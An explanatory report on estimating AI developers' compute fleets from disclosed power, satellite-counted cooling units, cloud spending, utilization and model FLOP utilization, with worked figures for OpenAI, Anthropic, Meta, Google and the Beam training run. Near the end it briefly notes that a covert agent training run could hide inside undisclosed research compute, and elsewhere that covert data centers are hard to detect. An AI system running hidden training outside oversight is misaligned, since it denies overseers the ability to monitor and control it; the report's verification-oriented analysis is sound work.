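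### The rest of the IT load

Epoch AI multiplies server power by an "IT overhead" of 1.14 to cover network switches, storage and other IT equipment. It bases this figure on talks with experts and a reference design for GB200 racks. Meta's plan suggests a higher overhead of about 1.2, since it gave 8% of the site's power to the network that links the GPUs and 10% of most of the remainder to supporting servers.

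Meta's site is a good test of estimating chip count from power because the company published both figures. Dividing 150 MW by Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per chip gives about 72,000 chips, 14% below the actual 83,000. That assumes the 150 MW is IT power. An outsider who took it for facility power and first divided by a PUE of 1.2 would get 60,000 chips, which is 28% too low.

Ardestani and colleagues don't say what the 150 MW covers, but their description of the wiring makes it fairly clear. The site has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall, so 60 switchboards. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of IT equipment per switchboard, which would give exactly 150 MW. For this site it planned for 2.7 MW of IT equipment plus 0.3 MW of cooling per switchboard, so the "150 MW" site has 162 MW for IT and 180 MW in total. Starting from 162 MW, Epoch AI's wattage per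 chip gives 78,000 chips, only 7% too low. The wattage was therefore a smaller problem here than knowing what the headline power figure covers, and most outsiders have only the headline figure.

### Why a hot day matters

Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025. The Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. Someone who knew a site's facility power but not what kind of operator ran it could be off by about 30% from PUE alone.

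Both of those are annual averages, which divide a year's total energy by the energy that went to IT equipment. An estimate of capacity needs the peak PUE, the ratio when the site is drawing as much power as it can. The peak is higher than the average because cooling takes more power in hot weather. Meta tracked the cooling load on one switchboard through the first ten months of 2025, and in summer it sometimes exceeded the planned 0.3 MW for short periods. The operator has to reserve power for hot days, even if it goes unused in winter, so Epoch AI uses 1.2 for Google instead of 1.09. At a 100 MW site, using the annual average would put IT power at 92 MW instead of 83 MW and make the chip count 10% too high.

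Power used for cooling is also hard to separate from power used for computing. Newkirk and colleagues point out that the fans inside an Nvidia server count as IT load, even though they are there for cooling, because they are behind the same meter as the chips. Moving that cooling to a building-wide system would raise the PUE and lower the power per server, even with the same chips doing the same work. An estimator who takes the PUE from one kind of building and the server power from another may count the fans' power twice or leave it out.

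### Capacity and metered energy

A site's power capacity is the most power it can draw at one moment, which is evidence of how many chips it has. Metered energy is the total energy the site used over a month or a year, which is evidence of how much computing the chips did.

Suppose the 100 MW site from the example holds 57,000 H100s, and its meter shows 525,600 megawatt-hours for the year. That's an average of 60 MW, or about 55 MW of IT power at an average PUE of 1.1. Dividing by 1,453 watts per chip gives fewer than 38,000 chips, about a third below the true number, because the calculation assumes every chip runs at its rating all year.

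The Brookhaven numbers allow a better guess. If an H100 server draws 76% of its rating in training and 18% when idle, and the network's draw rises and falls with the servers', then this bill fits either 57,000 chips training 82% of the time or 49,000 training all the time. The bill therefore leaves the number of chips uncertain by about 16%, but the amount of work by only 5% (47,000 versus 49,000 H100-years).

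This supports the view of Wasil and colleagues that a good energy measurement gives a reasonable approximation of FLOP, as long as the 76% figure is right. A server training the image classifier with small batches drew only 46%, so a site full of jobs like that would need far more chip-hours to use the same amount of energy. Some of the power may also do no useful work. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause together to exchange data, and the sudden drops in demand can disturb the grid. To fill these pauses, Meta's engineers built software that runs dummy calculations and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip.

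Power meters also have errors. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently reported more power than the racks used, so Meta corrects the readings against sensors on the panels that feed several racks. An outside verifier who had only the power supplies' readings would overestimate the racks' energy use.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI rents chips from several cloud companies, so there is no single site to examine. The main evidence comes from its chief financial officer. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She didn't say whether she meant IT power or facility power, or which point in each year the figures describe. Epoch AI treats them as year-end values, a natural reading because she set them beside revenue run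 rates, which also describe a single moment.

Epoch AI's simulation starts from 1,900 MW and adjusts it in stages. The last column of the table below shows how much the estimated fleet would change if only that row's input moved to either end of its range.

| Input | 90% range | Effect on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to a tenth of a gigawatt | ±34 MW | ±2% |
| IT power or facility power | ×0.73 to ×1.05 | −26% to +6% |
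| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | ×0.90 to ×1.20 | −13% to +15% |
| Deployment lag | 0.5 to 2 quarters | −17% to +16% |
| IT overhead | 1.00 to 1.35 | −16% to +14% |

The adjustments to the disclosed figure give a median of 1,950 MW of IT power, with an interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW. Epoch AI then has to guess which chips OpenAI ran on that power. Because OpenAI mostly rents on multi-year contracts, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match what Nvidia was selling at the time. The result depends on the deployment lag because Blackwell sales only took off during 2025. If chips took six months to go into service, more of OpenAI's additions that year were Hoppers, which do less computing per megawatt.

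Dividing the power by the watts per chip, including overhead, gives 1.74 million H100e (interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). That is roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, between 690 for the H100 and 1,210 for the GB200. The change in chip mix also explains why OpenAI's power grew about 3.2-fold during 2025 while its estimated compute grew 4.5-fold.

The weakest input is the choice between IT and facility power. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power and a 10% chance on facility power, and for facility power it divides by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. It favors IT power because technology companies usually quote it, and because the facility reading leads to a fleet of just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch found surprisingly low. The second reason is a bit circular, because it uses an expectation about the fleet's size to interpret evidence about that size. Epoch may well be right, but if the figure is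 facility power, a fleet of just over 1 million is below the bottom of its own interval.

OpenAI could settle this in one sentence, which would remove most of the uncertainty at the low end of the estimate. The high end would hardly change, because it depends on the other inputs. If OpenAI also said which chips it runs, that would help narrow the high end by removing the uncertainty about the mix.

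### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a number from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI argued that it had a lasting advantage in compute and put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW against its own 1.9 GW (Quartz, 2026). The journalist Tae Kim, who reviewed the memo, described the Anthropic figures as OpenAI's own estimates. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* also gives the forecasts for Anthropic, which are 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027.

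A company telling investors that it is ahead has a motive to understate its competitor's power. Epoch AI widens the range about equally in both directions, to between 1.0 and 1.9 GW, so it makes no particular allowance for that motive. The low end also has to cover the chance that OpenAI meant facility power.

Later reporting gives the memo some support. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Both figures fit OpenAI's forecasts, though the article doesn't specify whether they refer to IT or facility power either.

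Anthropic's chip mix takes more work than OpenAI's because the company uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They do different amounts of computing per megawatt of IT power:

| Chip | Watts per installed chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 690 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 750 |
| Google's TPUs (fleet average) | | | 1,010 |
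| GB300 | 2,220 | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |

Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 made up 52% of Anthropic's IT power, with a range of 35% to 70%. It treats everything else as one group at 977 H100e per megawatt, and allows for errors of roughly 20% in the efficiency of both groups. The blend comes to 865 H100e per megawatt, and the final step is a multiplication:

> 1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

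The interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million chips, and most of that width comes from the memo's power figure. Varying that figure alone from 1.0 to 1.9 GW changes the estimated fleet size by −28% to +37%, while raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, held about 200,000 H100e, and at least one industry analyst thinks it was Anthropic's too. So Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium. The model implies about 540,000, which is within that range. However, the estimators chose the 52% share by looking at Project Rainier, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

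Amazon's disclosed total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in early 2026 puts a firmer limit on Anthropic's Trainium2 fleet, because all of those chips together would draw only about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic had about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips in use, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer. A much larger fleet would approach the limit.

### Counting cooling units from space

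When a company discloses nothing, the buildings themselves are still visible. AI data centers give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside, on the roof or along the walls, and high-resolution satellite images show the individual fans. Epoch AI's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on features such as the number and diameter of the fans. They then estimate a site's power as

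> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The calculation includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives facility power.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by a standard conversion. Few estimates match this closely. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. Where the researchers had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. They also calculate that 80% of their IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For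 an estimate of 100 MW, that is a range of 71 to 140 MW, and the true value should fall outside such a range at one site in five.

The method is probably less accurate than the 77% to 118% range suggests. The largest error was higher before the researchers tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the model may perform worse on new sites. Misidentifying equipment can also produce errors far larger than a factor of 1.4. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which they realized was impossible for a building of that size.

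Air quality permits provide separate evidence of a data center's power capacity. Data centers have diesel generators for backup, and because these pollute the air, American operators normally need a permit that lists their number and size. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have far fewer, and an estimate for such a site based on the permit alone would be much too low. Companies also change their plans after filing them.

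Combining sources gives the best results. Epoch AI had six separate estimates of facility power per building for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest estimate was 37% above the lowest, even though this is one of the best-documented AI sites in the world.

Converting a site's power into a number of chips requires knowing the chip type, and from above a building full of H100s looks much like one full of GB200s. Without better information, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. That guess matters more each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power today and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by late 2028. Power would grow 1.7-fold and compute 4.5-fold, so an outsider who watched only the cooling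 units would miss most of the growth in compute.

### Sites that nobody has found

Adding up known sites gives a total only if the list is complete, and the available list is far from complete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute in December 2026, with an interval from 30% to 79%, and acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could be missing. Standard Amazon buildings can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that other public listings of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy.

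Small sites may become more important. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies have been looking for data centers of 20 to 30 MW while they wait for larger ones. A site with 25 MW of IT power could hold about 12,000 GB200s, or 30,000 H100e. Ten such sites would add 300,000 H100e, nearly half of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

Scher and Thiergart think anyone checking an international agreement should concentrate on tracking chips, because they expect covert data centers to be hard to detect. Improvements in distributed training, which splits one training run across several sites, would also let many small buildings replace a large one.

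Even a perfect survey would not show who uses each site, because the contracts are often secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha data center but marks the entry as speculative.

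## How well does spending reveal the amount of compute?

Secret contracts can hide which data centers a developer uses, but the developer still has to pay for them. An outsider who knows the size of the bill doesn't need to find the buildings. The conversion takes two steps:

> Run rate = yearly bill, adjusted to a particular date
>
> H100e = run rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours in a year)

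Estimating compute from spending suits developers that rent most of their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Big cloud contracts often require the customer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips, so a bill is better evidence of how many chips a developer rents than of how heavily it uses them. Developers seldom publish their bills and almost never publish the price per hour.

Anthropic partly changed this on October 26, 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later amendments disclose compute costs. Epoch AI had made its estimates a month earlier from press reports, so the filing is a rare chance to check them.

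### Anthropic at the end of 2024

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. To estimate the fleet on December 31, 2024, Epoch AI needed the rate at which Anthropic was spending on that day. Because spending was rising, the rate was probably above the 2024 average and below the 2025 average. If spending grew at the same percentage rate throughout both years, then

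> run rate at the end of 2024 = 2025 bill × k ÷ (eᵏ − 1)

where k is the natural logarithm of the growth from one year's bill to the next. The bill grew 2.72-fold, so k is 1.0 and the run rate is about $4.0 billion a year.

Real growth is rarely that regular, so Epoch AI multiplies k by a factor between 0.9 and 1.5, with a median of 1.16. A factor above 1 means that spending rose faster during 2025 than the yearly totals suggest, so it must have started lower to reach the same total for the year. With the median factor, the run rate falls to about $3.6 billion.

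The price is harder to pin down. H100s on one-year contracts cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid less than that, because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. On the other hand, the reported bill may include costs other than chip time, which raises the effective price. The estimators settled on $1.50 to $2.50, with a median of $1.95:

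> $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, or from 31% below the median to 43% above it. The last column below shows how much the estimated fleet size changes if only that row's input moves to the low or high end of its range.

| Input | Range | Effect on the fleet (low end / high end) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | $2.08–3.0 billion | −12% / +13% |
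| 2025 bill | $5.67–8.16 billion | −6% / +6% |
| Growth factor within 2025 | 0.9–1.5 | +16% / −19% |
| Price per H100e-hour | $1.50–2.50 | +30% / −22% |

The 2025 bill has little effect on the estimate because a larger bill also implies steeper growth, so the spending rate at the start of the year barely changes. The hourly price matters most, and Epoch AI had no report of what Anthropic paid.

### What an hour of chip time costs

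The price of rented chips depends heavily on contract length. Cloud companies charge the most for on-demand chips, which customers can rent by the hour and give up at any time, because the chips may then stand idle. A developer that commits to several years takes on that risk itself and gets a lower price.

Chip generation matters too. A survey by SemiAnalysis in August 2025 gave these three-year contract prices, which Epoch AI used for the cloud chips that Meta rents:

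| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| H200 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| GB200 | $3.30 | $1.30 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | $1.57 |

An H200 costs 23% more than an H100 because it has more memory, although its rated 8-bit speed is the same. A GB200 costs two and a half times as much as an H100, which matches its extra speed. Dividing a GB200 bill by the chip's $3.30 price without converting the chip count to H100 equivalents would underestimate the fleet's compute by 60%.

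Custom chips can be much cheaper than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. Google's own lab also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks its cost may be under $1 per H100e-hour. Anthropic does pay a margin on the TPUs it rents, but the size of that margin isn't public. Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so Anthropic's prices may differ from what an unrelated customer would pay.

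To see how much the price matters, suppose a developer's bill is running at $10 billion a year:

| Price per H100e-hour | Where the price comes from | Fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | A made-up on-demand list price | 285,000 |
| $3.00 | One-year H100 contract, 2023 | 381,000 |
| $1.95 | Epoch AI's median for Anthropic, end of 2024 | 585,000 |
| $1.30 | Three-year H100 contract, August 2025 | 878,000 |
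| $1.00 | Top of the likely range for Google's own TPUs | 1,142,000 |

The estimated fleet is three times as large at the three-year contract price as at the on-demand price. Most developers of this size sign long contracts, so the on-demand price is the wrong one, but it is the easiest to find because cloud companies post it online.

Part of a cloud bill pays for storage, ordinary processors and technical support rather than AI chips. If these make up 10% of the bill, an estimator who treats all of it as chip time will overestimate the number of chips by about 11%. Anthropic's compute costs include cloud fees, data center facilities, rented data center space, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Where Anthropic leases the machines and pays for the building and electricity separately, a cloud rental price is the wrong figure to divide its spending by.

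Prices also change after a developer signs a contract. Rental prices fell from 2023 to 2025, but Epoch AI reports that they rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for scarce chips. A developer with a three-year contract from 2025 still pays the 2025 price, so dividing its 2026 bill by the new market price would underestimate its fleet by about 23%.

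The shortage has also pushed Anthropic into expensive deals. Its deal with SpaceX for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year. If the part of Colossus 2 is small, Anthropic is paying as much as $5.70 per H100e-hour for the roughly 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1. Epoch AI suspects that this includes a large premium. Assuming a price of $2 per H100e-hour would give an estimate of about 856,000 H100e, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 1.

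The deal's value has since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the SpaceXAI deal at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 2.1 million H100e, more than both Colossus sites held in mid-2026. Either the sites are growing very quickly or the price is well above $2.

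Anthropic's latest results show the same problem for the company as a whole. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $5 billion of that paid for short-term capacity. Anthropic said this capacity was significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts but gave neither price. If the multi-year contracts cost $1.50 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's average fleet over the quarter would have been 3.0 million H100e with short-term capacity at the same price, 2.2 million at $3, and 1.9 million at $5.

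Anthropic also expects to use more short-term compute in the near future, so the average price it pays may keep rising even if the market price stays flat.

### From a year's bill to a single day

When spending triples in a year, the total for the year says little about the rate on December 31. The new filing makes it possible to measure the gap. Anthropic didn't give every quarter's cost in dollars, but the press coverage contains enough to work them out:

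| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $5.55 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $9.86 billion | $39.4 billion |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of its $376 million revenue in the first quarter of 2025, which gives the top row. Subtracting that from the $2.33 billion it spent in the first half of the year gives the second row. The third-quarter row relies on spending in the first nine months of 2026, which was $18.8 billion according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), up 329% from a year earlier according to Financial Express' *Anthropic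 revised S-1* (2026). The fourth-quarter row is the least certain, because it subtracts spending in the first nine months of 2025 from a $7.3 billion total for the year that may cover slightly different costs.

Spending grew by about 45% a quarter during 2025, or roughly 4.5-fold annualized, while the yearly totals grew 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's growth factor should therefore have been about 1.5, the top of its range. Working back from the first quarter gives a run rate of about $3.1 billion at the end of 2024 and, at $1.95 an hour, a fleet of about 180,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 209,000 was about 15% too high, well within its interval. The price is as uncertain as before because the filing doesn't disclose it.

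When spending is growing quickly, the total for a year is a poor guide to a developer's compute at year-end. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, but by the end of December it was spending at a rate of about $12.6 billion a year. Using the yearly total as the year-end rate would underestimate the fleet by 42%. At $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, the year-end rate gives 900,000 to 1.1 million H100e, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate from power.

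Even a quarterly bill can be out of date. Anthropic's compute costs rose 78% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. If they rose at that pace within the third quarter too, the run rate at the end of September was about $52 billion, 31% above the quarter's average.

Announced contracts are a poor guide to current spending because payments start only when the chips arrive. Meta's deal with CoreWeave is worth $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue, and only two customers accounted for more than 10% of it. Epoch AI thinks these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta accounted for at most 10%, or about $800 million a year, which is about a third of the contract's average.

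Anthropic's commitments are larger and raise the same difficulty. It has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute, with about $70 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. These agreements suggest where its spending is heading, but the payments depend partly on suppliers delivering on time. Anthropic can also cancel the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

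### OpenAI's bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. (The first figure happens to match the one reported for Anthropic a year later.) Epoch AI converted these totals to run rates at each year-end and divided by the GPU-hour prices of the time:

| Date | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Ends against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 | 297,000–773,000 | −41% / +53% |
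| End of 2025 | 1,640,000 | 1,140,000–2,410,000 | −30% / +47% |

If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, its annual rate was about $10 billion at the end of 2024 and $24 billion at the end of 2025. At those rates, the median compute estimates correspond to roughly $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour, which fits the fall in rental prices over that period.

To estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2024, an estimator can use the totals for 2024 and 2025. For the end of 2025, only the 2025 total is available, so the estimate depends on how fast spending kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has put the company's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion in testimony. If that proves right, and spending grows smoothly through 2025 and 2026, the annual rate at the end of 2025 was nearer $27 billion than $24 billion. That would raise the estimated fleet by about 11%, to 1.8 million H100e.

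Epoch AI prefers its power-based estimate of OpenAI's compute, mainly because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the spending method needs extra assumptions to turn yearly totals into run rates. The two methods give nearly the same answer for the end of 2025, but for 2024 the spending estimate is about a third higher.

### Who published the numbers?

Most public figures for what developers spend on compute started as leaks or press reports. Those behind the estimates above have quite different origins:

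| Figure | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cloud compute, 2024 and 2025 | $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, all costs, 2025 | $34 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, compute planned for 2026 | $50 billion | Testimony by its president |
| Anthropic, cloud compute, 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion | Press reports |
| Anthropic, compute, 2025 | $7.3 billion | Press report on a draft of the stock-market filing |
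| Anthropic, compute, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Stock-market filing |
| Anthropic, compute, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | Amended stock-market filing |

The press reports about Anthropic were fairly good. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, saw a draft of the filing and put the 2025 figure at $7.3 billion. That is 7% more than The Information's $6.8 billion and within Epoch AI's 20% margin. Some earlier reports described forecasts, such as the projections The Information reported in December 2025, which Anthropic itself labeled "optimistic", according to Epoch AI. They put revenue for the year at $4.5 billion, and the filing shows $4.59 billion.

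A stock-market filing is more trustworthy than a leak, partly because a company that misstates its costs in a filing can face lawsuits and prosecution. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts, but they generally don't audit the quarterly figures. Anthropic had amended its filing three times by November 17, 2026, and the November 2 amendment added third-quarter figures.

OpenAI has filed for an IPO only confidentially and has put off its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) notes that close to half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That would be up to $17 billion, close to the $16.3 billion in press reports, but the match may be a coincidence,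 because some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute and OpenAI also rents chips from Oracle and CoreWeave.

Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's filing gives no breakdown by chip type and no figure in gigawatts, the details an outsider most needs to estimate the number of chips from the bill.

The filing partly shows how Anthropic uses its compute. Of the $8.95 billion it spent in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would buy about 340,000 H100-years in six months. A covert agent training run would fall into this category, which Anthropic doesn't break down further.

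## How much of a fleet's rated capacity becomes useful calculation?

An outsider who knew exactly which chips a developer had would still know only what those chips could do at full speed. In practice some are broken, some have no job, and the rest spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. This formula gives the useful work that a group of chips does:

> operations = chips × rated speed × seconds × utilization × MFU

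Utilization accounts for the time when available chips have no job. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) accounts for losses inside a job, when chips do less of the model's arithmetic than their rated speed allows.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s available for 90 days. An H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format that most training uses. If the chips run jobs 80% of the time at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 35%, they do about 2.2 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP, or 28% of the 7.7 × 10²⁶ they could have done running nonstop at their rated speed.

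### Chips without work

Chips break down and need maintenance, so operators keep spares. Reflection AI, a developer of openly released models, trained its Beam model on racks of 72 GB300s but gave the main job only 64 chips in each rack (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The other eight stood by to replace chips that failed and did lower-priority work in the meantime. An outsider who assumed the run used every chip in those racks would have overestimated its size by 12.5%.

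Functioning chips can also sit idle. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of clusters at the Chinese company Alibaba, which had plenty of free chips in total. But those chips were scattered across machines, had too few CPUs beside them, were too far apart on the network, or were reserved by particular users.

Utilization outside the AI labs is often very low. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of the jobs on a university cluster of 319 GPUs kept the chips' processing units less than 5% busy on average. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports average utilization of 5% on ordinary companies' cloud clusters, based on data from Cast AI, a software vendor.

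These numbers are poor evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Many university clusters give each job sole use of its chips, even if the job barely uses them, while a developer that is short of chips usually has research experiments waiting to run on any that are idle. Reflection AI's scheduler ranks every job and interrupts or moves less important ones when a more important job needs their chips. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), another study of an academic cluster, warns that its utilization figures don't represent the whole industry.

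None of the five developers in Epoch AI's table routinely publishes its utilization, so the 80% in the example above is a guess. Epoch AI's fleet estimates already leave out chips that owners have bought but not installed, so a utilization figure applied to those estimates shouldn't subtract those chips again.

### Time lost to failures

The chips in a large training run work in sync, so when one fails, they usually all stop. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeats whatever it had done since. Reflection AI tracks these losses with a measure called goodput, the share of the run's time spent on steps that contributed to the final model.

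Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days with a goodput of 77%, so about five days produced nothing for the model. For 1.7 of those days, Reflection AI was using the cluster for something else. Excluding that time raises goodput to about 83%.

The run also recovered from interruptions 103 times, about once every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes, and 103 recoveries of that length add up to only 0.7 days. The remaining 2.6 days presumably went to repeated work and some much longer interruptions.

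Goodput also leaves out the compute lost while chips get back up to speed after a failure. After each restart, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal MFU, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow recoveries lowered the average MFU from 21% to 18%.

Goodput was 92.3% over the last 3.4 days of the run, after Reflection AI had fixed many of the problems. Bigger runs need better recovery, because at the same failure rate per chip, a run on ten times as many chips would stop about every half hour, before it had fully recovered from the previous stop.

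Multiplying the 18% average MFU by the 77% goodput gives about 14% of the chips' rated 16-bit capacity. The size of the training job provides a check on that figure. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Each token used 23.4 billion of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

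> Needed: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> Rated: 6,144 chips × 2,250 trillion per second × 1.89 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The ratio is about 13%, close to 14%. Both calculations use the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, so they can't test it, but they suggest that the published MFU and goodput account for nearly all of the lost capacity.

### MFU in recent training runs

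Forecasters often assume an MFU of 30% to 40%. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used 40% to convert the future fleets of leading developers into FLOP. Some recent training runs exceeded 40%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 trillion useful operations a second on each H100, which is an MFU of 56%.

The largest models now tend to use a much smaller share of their chips' rated capacity, partly because many of them are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters but uses under 5% of them for any one token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, and passing tokens between chips takes time without adding to the FLOP count.

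*MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a system for training mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. When the engineers spread the same batch of data over more chips, MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9%. Among the several kinds of GPU they tested, MFU was lower on the more powerful ones, probably because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory and network speed. If so, when a developer replaces its Hoppers with Blackwells, its useful compute grows by a smaller percentage than its H100e total.

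The lowest MFU reported for a large fleet is SpaceXAI's, at around 11% on about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. The figure comes from a leaked internal memo described in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The article doesn't make clear whether this average includes idle chips. If it does, multiplying it by utilization would count the idle time twice.

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
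|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% |
| *MegaScale-MoE* | H800 | 28–32% |
| Beam pretraining, at steady speed | GB300 | 21% |
| Beam pretraining, with slow restarts | GB300 | 18% |
| Beam, later training with a 32,000-token context | GB300 | 13.7% |
| SpaceXAI, whole fleet | Various Nvidia | about 11% |
| Beam, later training with a 512,000-token context | GB300 | 7.7% |

The context in the table is the amount of text the model handles at once.

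MFU also depends on which chip speed engineers measure against. An H100's rated 16-bit speed is 989 trillion operations a second, but *Deep Ignorance* cites an estimate that the chip can reach at most 794.5 trillion when multiplying matrices. Measured against that lower speed, the same run has an MFU of 70% instead of 56%. Someone who multiplied the 70% by the rated speed would overestimate the useful work by 25%.

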